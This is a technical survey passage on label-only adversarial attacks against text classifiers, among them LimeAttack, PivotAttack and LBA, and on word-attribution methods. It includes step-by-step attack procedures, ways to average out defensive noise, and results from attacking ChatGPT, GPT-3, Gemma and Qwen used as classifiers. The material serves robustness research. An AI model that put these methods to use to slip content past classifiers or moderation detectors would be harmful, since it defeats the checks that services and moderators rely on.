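Rusert's RedHerring attack tries to discredit the detector by inserting words that trigger it while the classifier still gives the correct label. Moderators who check the flagged texts find nothing wrong and may stop trusting the detector. The attack lowered WDR's accuracy by an average of 39 points. However, the attacker needs access to the detector's scores, which a service has little reason to reveal, and a simple check of the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy.

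Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat AdvFooler's noise by sending each text several times and averaging the answers, but they didn't test this. Averaging 16 answers would cut the noise to a quarter of its size. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review would then take 3,456 queries instead of 216, so the noise would work best together with a limit on queries.

Sample Shielding still worked when the attacker knew about it. Rusert and Srinivasan let four existing attacks query a copy of the model that already used the defense, and the attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in all but one combination of attack, model and dataset. Success rates were lower than when the attacker didn't know about the defense, partly because the random sampling made the model's answers to the attacker's queries unreliable. But each test used only 100 texts, and none of the four attacks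 was designed to average out the randomness.

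## From 2023: finding the deciding words when only the label is visible

A service can make its model harder to attack by hiding the confidence scores. Deletion scores are then almost useless to an attacker, because removing one word rarely flips the label. Most early label-only attacks therefore made many random changes at once, without ranking the words first, and then undid as many as they could. LimeAttack, VIWHard and PivotAttack instead look for the deciding words before changing anything.

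### Working back from a heavily altered text

*TextHacker* (2022) describes two of the early attacks. TextDecepter looks for the most important sentence, then the critical word in it. HLBB replaces words with random synonyms until the label flips, then uses a genetic algorithm to recombine altered texts over many rounds and get closer to the original. TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack start like HLBB but search differently for a smaller change.

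Several of these attacks restore original words, which can reveal the words that matter. Suppose the random start turns the invented review "Great acting saves dull plot" into "Terrific performing rescues boring story", which the model labels negative. The attacker restores one word at a time and keeps the original word if the label stays negative. If only "terrific" and "rescues" affect the confidence, the attacker can restore "acting", "dull" and "plot". Restoring "great" or "saves" makes the label positive again, so those two must stay changed. The attacker has identified them with five queries and no confidence scores. However, this works only if the random start found damaging substitutes for the right words, and a long text has many more changes to undo.

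LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, also counts how often changing each position has flipped the label. If $f(j)$ is the count for position $j$, the position gets the weight

$$A(j) = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

A position with three flips gets 7.4 times the weight of a position with one. LBA multiplies this weight by a score for the quality of the altered text and uses the product to choose, partly at random, which texts to query. With the quality score alone, 22% of the texts it sent flipped the label, compared with 29% when it also used the counts. The counts cover only words that the random start had already changed, so they can't identify a deciding word that the start left unchanged.

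With 50 queries, LBA and the other label-only attacks each flipped BERT's label for 91% of short film reviews. Their success rates are the same because they share a starting procedure. LBA changed 14% of the words, while the others changed 22% to 31%, or four to six words in a 20-word review. GPT-4o gave the original label to only 61% to 66% of the altered texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones, so many of these attacks probably succeeded by changing the meaning. When an attack may change only one or two words, success rates are much lower and the choice of words matters more.

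### How LimeAttack ranks words from labels

Zhu and colleagues start from the unaltered text and use LIME to choose where to attack. LimeAttack works as follows:

1. It masks random words to create as many altered texts as the original has words, and asks the victim model for the label of each.
2. It writes the labels as numbers and fits LIME's linear formula to them. The coefficient of each word is its score.
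3. It leaves out common function words and sorts the rest by score.
4. It looks up the 50 nearest synonyms of each word, using word vectors like TextFooler's.
5. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries the synonyms and checks the label. If any of them flip it, LimeAttack returns the flipped text that is closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps up to ten altered texts and tries synonyms for the next word in all of them.

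At this last step, a score-based attack would keep the texts with the lowest confidence. LimeAttack doesn't have access to the confidence, so it keeps some of the texts most similar to the original, some of the least similar and some random ones. In a test on short film reviews with BERT, the attack succeeded 39.3% of the time with this mixture, compared with 35.8% when it kept only the most similar texts, 32.1% with only random ones and 31.5% with only the least similar.

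LIME normally gives more weight to texts that have lost few words. In LimeAttack the weight is $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is 25 and $d$ is a cosine similarity between 0 and 1. As printed, the formula gives every text a weight between 0.998 and 1, so the regression is practically unweighted. The software may scale $d$ differently.

The larger problem is that 18 masked texts are too few to determine the scores of an 18-word review, and labels carry even less information than confidences when flips are rare. If each masked text has a 10% chance of flipping the label, the chance that none of the 18 does is 15%. In that case, every word gets the same score, so the ranking is arbitrary.

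### Masking the invented review two words at a time

In the invented review, which has ten pairs of words, masking pairs works better than masking single words. The table assumes that the words' effects add up. The attacker sees only the last column.

| Words masked | Hidden confidence in "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| great, saves | 0.40 | negative |
| great, acting | 0.52 | positive |
| acting, saves | 0.56 | positive |
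| great, plot | 0.57 | positive |
| saves, plot | 0.61 | positive |
| great, dull | 0.69 | positive |
| acting, plot | 0.73 | positive |
| saves, dull | 0.73 | positive |
| acting, dull | 0.85 | positive |
| dull, plot | 0.90 | positive |

The label flips only when the attacker masks both "great" and "saves". To score a word, the attacker counts "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, then compares the average label of the six texts that contain the word with the average of the four that don't.

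| Word | Average label with it | Average label without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| saves | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| acting | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| dull | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| plot | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |

"Great" and "saves" rank highest, as they did with the deletion scores. But the attacker can't tell from the labels which of the two matters more. Nor can the attacker tell "acting", which supports the positive label, from "dull", which counts against it.

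LimeAttack would send only five masked texts for a five-word review. If it picked five of these ten pairs at random, half the time it would miss the one that flips the label, and the labels would give no information about any word.

### LimeAttack's results with 100 queries

Zhu and colleagues compared LimeAttack with HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker on 1,000 texts from each dataset. Each attack had 100 queries per text and had to change less than 10% of the words. Each cell of the table gives LimeAttack's success rate, then its closest rival's.

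| Texts | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 49.9%, 49.4% | 47.6%, 45.8% | 29.2%, 27.0% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 42.8%, 40.0% | 40.1%, 39.8% | 27.8%, 26.1% |
| News topics | 20.9%, 20.5% | 17.3%, 16.5% | 14.6%, 13.7% |
| Yahoo questions | 43.7%, 41.8% | 40.3%, 38.4% | 37.4%, 36.3% |

LimeAttack beat its closest rival in all 12 comparisons, but by no more than 2.8 percentage points. In seven of them, the lead was not statistically significant at the 5% level, according to Zhu and colleagues' tests. On three sets of sentence pairs, where BERT judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the lead was between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

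Reviews in MR average 18 words, so the limit on changes lets an attack replace only one word in a typical review. The attack succeeds if it finds one word with a synonym that flips the label, so success on such a review doesn't show that it can find a group of words that decide the label together.

Two people checked each of 200 altered reviews. They agreed with the original label for 76.7% of them, compared with 81.2% of the unaltered reviews, and rated the similarity in meaning at 4.5 out of 5. The altered reviews kept their labels much better than texts in which LBA's rivals had changed a quarter of the words, though Zhu and colleagues used human judges, while Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the rivals' texts.

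Without a limit on queries, LimeAttack succeeded about as often as attacks that use confidence scores. Against BERT, it succeeded on 47.6% of the short reviews, while TextFooler, which uses those scores, succeeded on 46.5%. But LimeAttack used 821 queries per text, compared with 51 for TextFooler. Some of the extra queries make up for the missing confidence scores, and others are needed because LimeAttack keeps ten altered texts at each step, while TextFooler keeps one.

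### LimeAttack with and without its ranking

To find out how much the ranking contributes, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with random word selection and kept the rest of LimeAttack the same. They tested both versions on BERT with a budget of 1,000 queries.

| | MR, LIME | MR, random | SST-2, LIME | SST-2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.3% | 30.1% | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| Words changed | 5.6% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
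| Queries used | 153 | 157 | 133 | 148 |

The ranking raised the success rate by 9.2 points on MR and 4.4 on SST-2. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 6%, which doesn't match its table.) Changing randomly chosen words still achieved 77% and 88% of the full attack's success rate. On MR, the rule for choosing which altered texts to keep mattered almost as much as the ranking, since keeping only the least similar ones lowered the success rate by 7.8 points.

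Replacing LIME with SHAP or a decision tree made as little difference against BERT as it had against the convolutional network. On SST-2, the attack succeeded about 28% of the time with each method when it had 100 queries, and 42.5% of the time with LIME, 44.3% with SHAP and 44.1% with the tree when it had 2,000. A decision tree checks for words one after another, so it can represent a rule such as "negative if both 'great' and 'saves' are missing", while LIME's formula can only add up separate effects. But with only 100 queries, all three methods probably have too little information to find the deciding words.

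### Anchors: words that hold the label in place

A linear score assigns each word its own share of the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed a different type of explanation in 2018. An anchor is a group of words that keeps the label stable when the other words change. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) contains an early version of the idea. The precision of a group $S$ is

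$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid S)}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(z) = f(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $f$ gives the predicted label, and $D(z \mid S)$ produces altered texts $z$ that keep all the words in $S$ and change others at random. The bold 1 equals 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so $p_S$ is the share of altered texts that keep the original label, and estimating it requires only the predicted labels.

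A complete text is always an anchor, but a useless one, so the user sets a minimum precision and looks for a small group of words that meets it. *Nothing Else Matters* sets the goal of finding the shortest such group. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the aim as the widest coverage, meaning the rule applies to as many inputs as possible. Shorter anchors usually have wider coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives the example of a restaurant review in which four words together had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

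*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) shows that an anchor's precision is the same quantity as its measure of sufficiency.

A precision slightly below 1 can also be less informative than it seems. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 give no information about a model that could be an arbitrarily complex decision tree. The exceptions in such a tree can be anywhere, including among the inputs whose outputs someone wants to predict. Anchors become informative if the precision is exactly 1 or the tree's depth has a known limit. The proof is about numerical inputs, not text, but an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model can't assume a limit on its complexity either.

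The precision also depends on how the texts are altered. *GANchors* (2019) criticizes the original method for creating images unlike those the model was trained on, and uses a generative model to make more realistic ones. The same objection applies to replacing words in a text with a marker for an unknown word.

### From single words to pivot sets

VIWHard, published in 2025, looks for important words without querying the victim model. As *OASIS* describes it, the attacker trains a program on a local model to recognize vulnerable words, gets replacements from a masked language model and uses a genetic algorithm to combine them. Like Explain2Attack, it depends on the local model and the victim relying on the same words.

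Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object in *PivotAttack* that VIWHard and LimeAttack score words one at a time and can miss groups of words that matter together. Their attack looks for an anchor, which they call a pivot set, and then replaces the words in it. They require the set's precision, which they call "retention precision", to exceed 0.85.

Testing every possible group would take far too many queries, so PivotAttack builds the set one word at a time. At each step it has to find out which word to add, and it treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate set is a machine, and a play is one query. The search has these steps:

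1. It starts with an empty set and forms a candidate for each word in the text.
2. For each candidate, it keeps the chosen words, replaces others at random with an unknown-word marker, and counts how often the label stays the same.
3. It calculates a range in which the candidate's true retention precision probably lies.
4. It spends further queries where they are most useful, on the weakest of the leading candidates and the strongest of the rest.
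5. When it can tell them apart well enough, it keeps the best candidate. If that candidate's retention precision is above 0.85, the search ends. Otherwise the search adds another word.

The range for a candidate contains every value $q$ for which

$$N \cdot \Big( \hat{p} \log\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1 - \hat{p}) \log\frac{1 - \hat{p}}{1 - q} \Big) < \beta$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts tried for the candidate, $\hat{p}$ is the share that kept their label, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the search is. The bracket measures how badly $q$ fits the observed share. The range narrows as $N$ grows, because even a $q$ slightly different from $\hat{p}$ then exceeds the limit.

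Liang and colleagues illustrate the search with the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline". "Great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but its precision is still below the threshold. Adding "character" raises the precision above the threshold, so the pivot set is "great" and "character".

The attack then looks up the 50 words nearest to each pivot word and chooses the replacement that keeps the text closest to the original. If queries remain after it has changed the pivot words, it moves on to the other words in order of estimated retention precision.

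### How reliable is a pivot set found with 100 queries?

Liang and colleagues chose settings that make the bandit method's guarantee almost meaningless. They allow an error of 0.9 in retention precision and a failure probability of 0.85, so the method guarantees only a chance of at least 15% that the chosen set's precision is within 0.9 of the best set's. If the best set kept the label every time, a set that kept it 10% of the time would qualify.

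Stricter settings would require too many queries. PivotAttack reserves 80 of its 100 queries for the search and starts with five masked texts. If each word of an 18-word review got its own five, the first round alone would take 90 queries. The search must therefore use the same masked texts to test several words, or stop before it has tested every word.

Five answers per word also give a noisy estimate. If each of the 18 words had a true retention precision of 0.7, which is below the threshold, the chance that all five texts for a word keep their label would be $0.7^5$, or 17%. About three of the 18 words would then get a perfect score by chance.

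The researchers tested parts of the search with 300 queries. Without the bandit's refinement, success fell from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR and from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp. Skipping the extra checks on the best candidate made almost no difference, they say, because these checks rarely run.

Another test removed the step that recognizes texts with very stable labels and skips the search for pivot words in them. Success on MR then fell from 49.8% to 47.9%. The query budget applies to each text separately, so queries saved on one text can't be used on another. The step probably helps because the attack uses the saved queries to try more replacements in the same text, which may work better for such texts than looking for pivot words.

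### PivotAttack's results with 100 queries

The table shows success rates against BERT. HyGloadAttack, like HLBB, works back from random changes.

| Texts | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | VIWHard | HyGloadAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 47.5% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 30.6% | 27.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% | 36.6% | 39.0% | 36.0% |
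| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 13.4% | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 9.7% |

PivotAttack does best on three datasets, ties with HyGloadAttack on Yelp and loses to it on Amazon. On Yelp, PivotAttack changes 1.0% of the words, or between one and two in an average review, while LimeAttack changes 2.6%, or three or four.

Liang and colleagues tested five classifiers on these five datasets, and PivotAttack beat LimeAttack in all 25 combinations. Its largest lead was 7.4 points, for BERT on MR, and its median lead was 2.1 points. In their question-answering test, which allowed 300 queries and changes to 20% of the words, PivotAttack succeeded 48.3% of the time, TextHoaxer 45.7% and LimeAttack 43.2%.

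Comparisons between papers need more caution. Zhu and colleagues reported a 29.2% success rate for LimeAttack against BERT on MR with 100 queries, while Liang and colleagues measured 40.1% with the same dataset and budget. This 11-point difference is larger than PivotAttack's lead over LimeAttack in any of the 25 combinations.

Part of PivotAttack's advantage comes from being able to change more than 10% of the words as long as it has queries left. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10% in a test against a recurrent network, its success rate fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. LimeAttack scored 48.3% and 11.9% against the same network. If LimeAttack had to stay below 10% in that test too, as it did in its original tests, PivotAttack has no lead on MR under equal limits, and its lead on Yelp is half as large.

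This makes sense for short reviews. Two words are 11% of an 18-word text, so under a 10% limit an attack can't change both words of a pair such as "great" and "character". Finding groups of words instead of single words helps an attacker little if they may change only one.

### Why changing a pivot set need not flip the label

Liang and colleagues compare pivot words to load-bearing walls. They say that the label stays the same while the pivot words are intact, and that disturbing those words makes the model's confidence drop sharply. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because words that are sufficient for a label may not be necessary for it.

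The invented review shows the difference. Suppose an attacker can mask any word except "great". In the worst case, with "saves", "acting" and "plot" masked, the confidence is $0.80 - 0.18 - 0.06 - 0.01 = 0.55$, and the label is still positive. "Great" by itself therefore has a retention precision of 1 and is a perfect pivot set. "Saves" is also a perfect pivot set, with a worst case of 0.51. Yet masking only "great" leaves the confidence at 0.58, so the label doesn't flip, and masking only "saves" doesn't flip it either, because each word is enough to keep the label positive without the other.

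If a pivot set's retention precision is exactly 1, no change to the other words can flip the label, so a successful attack must change at least one pivot word. When a text has several separate such sets, the attack must change at least one word in each. In the invented review, it must change both "great" and "saves". A review that repeats its verdict in many ways has many pivot sets, so finding one of them is only a small part of the attacker's work.

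Two things weaken this logic in practice. With a threshold of 0.85, up to 15% of the masked texts may change their label with the pivot words intact, so the attacker can sometimes succeed without touching those words. The search also masks words, while the attack replaces them with synonyms, so an attacker might flip the label of the invented review by replacing "dull" with a harsher word and leaving "great" and "saves" alone.

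PivotAttack partly avoids the problem by moving on to other words when changing the pivot set isn't enough. In the invented review, it would change "great" and then "saves", which has the same retention precision. However, putting the remaining words in random order barely reduced its success, from 50.6% to 50.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 16.6% on Yelp. Liang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that changing the pivot words is usually enough. Alternatively, the attack may have so few queries or permitted changes left by then that it rarely tries many of the other words, whatever their order.

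### Do the chosen words make sense to people?

Liang and colleagues also asked ten computer science students to compare the words chosen by PivotAttack and LimeAttack, without telling them which attack was which. For each attack, the students first saw ten sentences with the two words it ranked as most important. They then answered 20 questions by guessing the attack's two words from a list of five. They predicted PivotAttack's choices slightly better and generally found them more reasonable. In a review that included "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack chose "even" and "it".

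An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one of the two words, so picking two of five words at random would succeed 70% of the time. This high chance rate makes it hard to tell a predictable attack from an unpredictable one, especially with ten participants.

LimeAttack may also have been at a disadvantage because the version in the study apparently didn't filter out function words. The students noticed that it often chose words such as "of". Zhu and colleagues remove function words before they rank the rest, using a standard list that includes both "of" and "it".

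Even a clear preference would show only that people find the words plausible. A model may rely on "it", even if that looks odd to a reader. Feng and colleagues found models that kept their answers when only a few meaningless words were left. Researchers could test which attack found the words the model relies on by masking each attack's two words and counting how often the label changes.

### What the small gap over random words implies

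Liang and colleagues measured the value of the pivot set by replacing it with random words and attacking the recurrent network again. The success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. The attack with random words therefore kept 82% and 91% of the full attack's success rate, similar to the result for LimeAttack.

The gap is small partly because many texts are easy to flip. *OASIS* notes that attacks can often flip fragile texts by changing a few words, "even at random positions". Flipping such a text doesn't show whether an attack found the deciding words. If we assume the full attack flips every text the random version flips, PivotAttack's search flipped 9% of the MR reviews and 4% of the Yelp reviews on which random words had failed. Under the same assumption, LimeAttack's ranking flipped 13% on MR and 6% on SST-2.

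These low shares don't prove that the searches found the wrong words, because an attack can identify the deciding words and still fail if replacing them with synonyms doesn't change the label. In one example from *OASIS*, HQA-Attack and VIWHard replaced the same word, but the result depended on the synonym. "Harshly" left DistilBERT's label unchanged, while "roughly" flipped it.

The random versions may also be better than they sound, because they use the same synonyms and can move on to other words when the first ones fail, so they sometimes reach the deciding words by chance. A fairer test would run the random version several times on each text, exclude the texts whose label flips almost every time, and compare the attacks on the rest. It could also mask the chosen words instead of replacing them, so that a lack of good synonyms wouldn't count against the ranking.

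### More queries favor working backwards

LimeAttack and VIWHard lose their advantage when the budget is larger, particularly on long texts. *OASIS* allowed 1,000 queries and changes to 10% of the words, but didn't include PivotAttack. The table compares four of the paper's success rates for attacks on SST-2 sentences and Yelp reviews.

| Attack | Convolutional network, SST-2 | Convolutional network, Yelp | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, Yelp |
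|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 35.3% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 19.0% |
| VIWHard | 32.9% | 18.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| TextHoaxer | 34.1% | 74.4% | 36.6% | 63.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 36.5% | 81.4% | 43.8% | 73.9% |

On the short sentences, the attacks that work back from random changes do only slightly better than LimeAttack against the convolutional network. On Yelp, HQA-Attack succeeds more than twice as often as LimeAttack against that network and almost four times as often against DistilBERT.

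LimeAttack's beam search may explain why it falls behind. An average Yelp review has 133 words, so ranking them takes 133 queries. Trying 50 synonyms for the first word takes another 50, and trying 50 for the second word in each of ten altered texts takes 500. If LimeAttack sends every candidate to the model, it runs out of queries while working on the third word, although the 10% limit would let it change 13. Stopping that early fits the measured perturbation rate of 2.4% against the convolutional network, or about three words per review.

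Many parts of a long review can support its label, so an attack that changes only two or three words will often fail, even if it picks the best ones. HQA-Attack starts with an altered text whose label has already changed, then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label changed. Against the convolutional network, its successful attacks on Yelp changed 3.7% of the words, or about five per review.

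## From 2023: applying the methods to large language models

A large language model can work as a text classifier if prompted for a one-word answer. LimeAttack and PivotAttack need only that word, so they can attack such a model just as they attack BERT. Explaining a longer answer is harder, because attribution scores measure changes in a number, but the model returns text.

### What changes when the model follows a prompt

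A prompted model's answer depends on both the instruction and the text to classify. LimeAttack and PivotAttack change only the text, because someone who posts a review, for example, can't edit the company's instruction to the model. Their results therefore hold for one wording of the instruction and might differ for another.

The same prompt can also produce different answers. With greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers should stay nearly the same. With top-p sampling, it picks at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports word scores for seven prompts and eight models under both settings.

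Random variation in a model's answers can look like the effect of an edit. Suppose a model labels a review positive in 90% of runs, and deleting a certain word doesn't change that rate. If someone sends each version of the review once, the two labels will still differ 18% of the time.

Random variation in the model's output is a bigger problem for an attack, because an attack stops the first time the label changes. If the model gives a wrong label in 2% of runs whatever the wording, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 queries will return a wrong label. Sending the final text several more times would expose such a false success.

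### LimeAttack against ChatGPT and GPT-3

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues took 100 short film reviews from the MR dataset and asked five models to label each one "positive" or "negative". LimeAttack had 100 queries per review.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before the attack | Success rate | Correct labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-L | 407 million | 87% | 42% | 33% |
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 79% | 52% | 39% |
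| Flan-T5 | 780 million | 93% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 175 billion | 82% | 61% | 52% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 175 billion | 92% | 25% | 18% |

The success rate also counts labels that were wrong before the attack, but the last column excludes them. ChatGPT mislabeled eight reviews before the attack and 25 after it, so LimeAttack flipped 17 of 92 correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues list GPT-3 and ChatGPT at the same size, but the attack flipped nearly three times as large a share of GPT-3's correct labels, so size alone can't explain the difference. They suggest that more accurate models resist attacks better. Their formula partly creates this relationship, since a less accurate model starts with more "successes", but the last column shows roughly the same pattern. The cause remains uncertain because there are only five models, and they also differ in training.

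They also sent ChatGPT 20 altered reviews from each of five attacks, all written to fool BERT. ChatGPT changed its label for four reviews each from LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker, and for two each from HLBB and TextHoaxer. A difference of two reviews is too small to rank the attacks, but the test shows that some edits work on a model the attacker never queried.

### PivotAttack against two small models

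Liang and colleagues attacked the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They tested both models zero-shot, meaning with an instruction but no training for the task, and also tested Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning it on each dataset. The table shows PivotAttack's success rates with 100 queries per text.

| Texts | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
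|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 62.2% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 54.6% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yahoo questions | 88.7% | 93.5% | 46.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 39.8% | 16.1% | 3.9% |

PivotAttack beat the seven other attacks in 14 of these 15 tests, but its margin over the next best was never more than 3 percentage points. In the remaining test, zero-shot Qwen2.5 on Amazon reviews, LimeAttack and TextHacker did better.

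The 93.5% on Yahoo questions looks alarming, but Qwen2.5 had sorted only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack. Gemma 3 had managed 19.6%, and guessing among the ten topics would achieve about 10%. (The prompt for this task included sample questions with their topics, so it wasn't strictly zero-shot.)

Liang and colleagues don't say whether their success rates include texts that the model had already mislabeled, but their figures suggest that they do. If so, the success rate for Qwen2.5 was 76.3% before PivotAttack changed a word. Each of the 120 success rates they report for these models, across eight attacks and five datasets, is at least as high as the model's original error rate. On Yelp, PivotAttack changed an average of 0.6% of the words for Gemma 3, less than one word in a review of average length, which would make sense if some of the "successes" needed no change.

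### How much fine-tuning protects the model

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They rewarded the model only for producing the right label.

Fine-tuning teaches a model what the labels mean and which words go with them. It may also make the model more confident, so an attacker has to lower its confidence further to flip the label. But the model can also learn shortcuts from its training data, which would give an attacker new words to exploit.

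The success rates fell on all five datasets after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model also made fewer mistakes before the attack. The next table excludes those original mistakes, assuming that the success rates include them. For example, the attack on zero-shot Qwen2.5 raised the share of wrong labels on Yahoo from 76.3% to 93.5%, so it flipped 73% of the labels that had been correct (17.2 of 23.7 percentage points).

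| Texts | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Correct labels flipped, zero-shot | Correct labels flipped, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 79.7% | 97.0% | 30% | 30% |
| SST-2 | 85.3% | 95.8% | 44% | 27% |
| Yahoo | 23.7% | 64.0% | 73% | 16% |
| Amazon | 88.5% | 97.1% | 12% | 4% |
| Yelp | 89.0% | 98.3% | 6% | 2% |

On MR, fine-tuning made the model more accurate but did not make its correct labels harder for an attack to change. On the other datasets, fine-tuning did make them harder to change, most of all on Yahoo, where the zero-shot model performed very poorly. These percentages are estimates because Liang and colleagues may have measured accuracy on a different sample of texts, and they left out texts that a model refused to label.

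Both models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and there appear to be no published tests of LimeAttack or PivotAttack on those. The largest models attacked in this line of work are older commercial ones such as ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which Guo and colleagues attacked with LBA. GPT-3 and ChatGPT reacted differently, so a newer model may not react as either of them did.

### Scoring words in a longer answer

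To score a word in a prompt that produces a longer answer, researchers first have to turn the answer into a number. One way is to keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how much less probable it becomes when the word is missing. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, the score of word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x \text{ without } w,\; y_{<t}) \big]$$

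where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $y_t$. Suppose a passage says "The museum opens at nine", and the model answers a question about it with "It opens at nine". Deleting "nine" from the passage might lower the probability of the last answer token from 0.95 to 0.05 and leave the others unchanged. The score is then $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$, and all of it comes from that one token. The sum therefore shows which part of the answer a word affects as well as how strongly.

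This requires the probabilities of particular tokens. If a service returns only text, one can remove the word from the input, have the model write a new answer $y'$, and use $1 - \text{sim}(y, y')$, where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar the two answers are. The choice of measure matters a lot. "It opens at ten" shares three of four words with the original answer but contradicts it, while "Nine o'clock" shares one word and means the same.

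Run-to-run variation affects this score. If pairs of answers to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.90, and deleting a word lowers the similarity to 0.85, only about 0.05 of the difference is due to the word. Using $1 - 0.85 = 0.15$ would triple the estimated effect.

A language model also chooses each token over every other token in the vocabulary, so a single score for an input word can mix several reasons for the choice. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) separates these reasons by explaining why the model chose one word rather than another. GPT-2 completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" made "barking" more likely than "crying", while "stop" made it more likely than "walking". A deletion-based version would measure how much removing "dog" narrows the gap between the log-probabilities of "barking" and "crying".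 Gniewkowski and colleagues compared two labels in a similar way for their targeted attack.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) explains the answers of closed models without access to their probabilities. It keeps the closed model's answer fixed and uses a smaller open model to calculate how probable that answer is under altered versions of the prompt. This avoids the cost and noise of generating a new answer each time. However, the resulting word scores describe the smaller model, and they explain the closed one only if both rely on the same words. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses cheaper models in place of large ones. A user could check such scores by deleting the highest-ranked words and sending the shortened prompt to the closed model.

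### Shapley values for a prompt

*Shapley in Context* (2026) explains the outputs, such as measures of risk, that large language models produce from financial text. It uses baseline Shapley values, which replace each missing part of the input with fixed neutral text. The paper proves that these scores satisfy several conditions that suit finance, including forms of monotonicity, which roughly means that a part with a stronger effect on the output should get a higher score.

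To illustrate the calculation, suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of "Great acting saves dull plot" and adds "Judge only the plot", and the model answers "negative". We score three parts: the added instruction, "great" and "dull". To leave out the instruction, we replace it with "Judge the whole review". To leave out either of the other two, we replace it with a neutral word. Each part can be kept or replaced, so there are eight possible prompts.

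| Parts kept | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.31 |
| great | 0.09 |
| dull | 0.42 |
| great, dull | 0.20 |
| instruction | 0.31 |
| instruction, great | 0.31 |
| instruction, dull | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.90 |

With three parts, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the effect of adding a part first, 1/3 to adding it last, and 1/6 to adding it after each of the other two. For "dull", this is

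$$\frac{0.42 - 0.31}{3} + \frac{0.20 - 0.09}{6} + \frac{0.90 - 0.31}{6} + \frac{0.90 - 0.31}{3} = 0.35$$

The instruction also gets 0.35, and "great" gets −0.11. The values add up to 0.59, the difference between the full prompt and the neutral one. "Dull" and the instruction share the credit because neither would have produced the answer alone.

The score of −0.11 for "great" is odd, because the word has no effect while the instruction is in place. The score comes entirely from prompts that asked the model to judge the whole review, which is a different task. Keeping the instruction fixed and scoring only the words of the review shows which of them mattered for this task, and gives "dull" a score of 0.59 and "great" a score of 0.

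*Shapley in Context* describes the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. Scoring sentences instead of words reduces it, since a prompt of eight sentences needs only 256 combinations, but the result no longer shows which word in a sentence mattered.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids this computation when an answer draws on a supplied passage. It stores each token of the passage with the text before it. For each token of the answer, it then looks for stored tokens that follow similar text. In the museum example, "It opens at" resembles "The museum opens at", and the next token in both is "nine", so the passage's "nine" gets credit. The method can calculate exact Shapley values for this lookup without sampling. But these values explain only the lookup, and the language model may have produced "nine" for another reason, which only altering the passage and querying the model again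 would show.

### Training a second network to choose the words

Strong language models often keep their answer when any single token is missing, so deletion scores can come out nearly equal for every token. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, give this as one reason to select groups of words instead. They train a small network, the selector, to find a few words that are enough for the right label:

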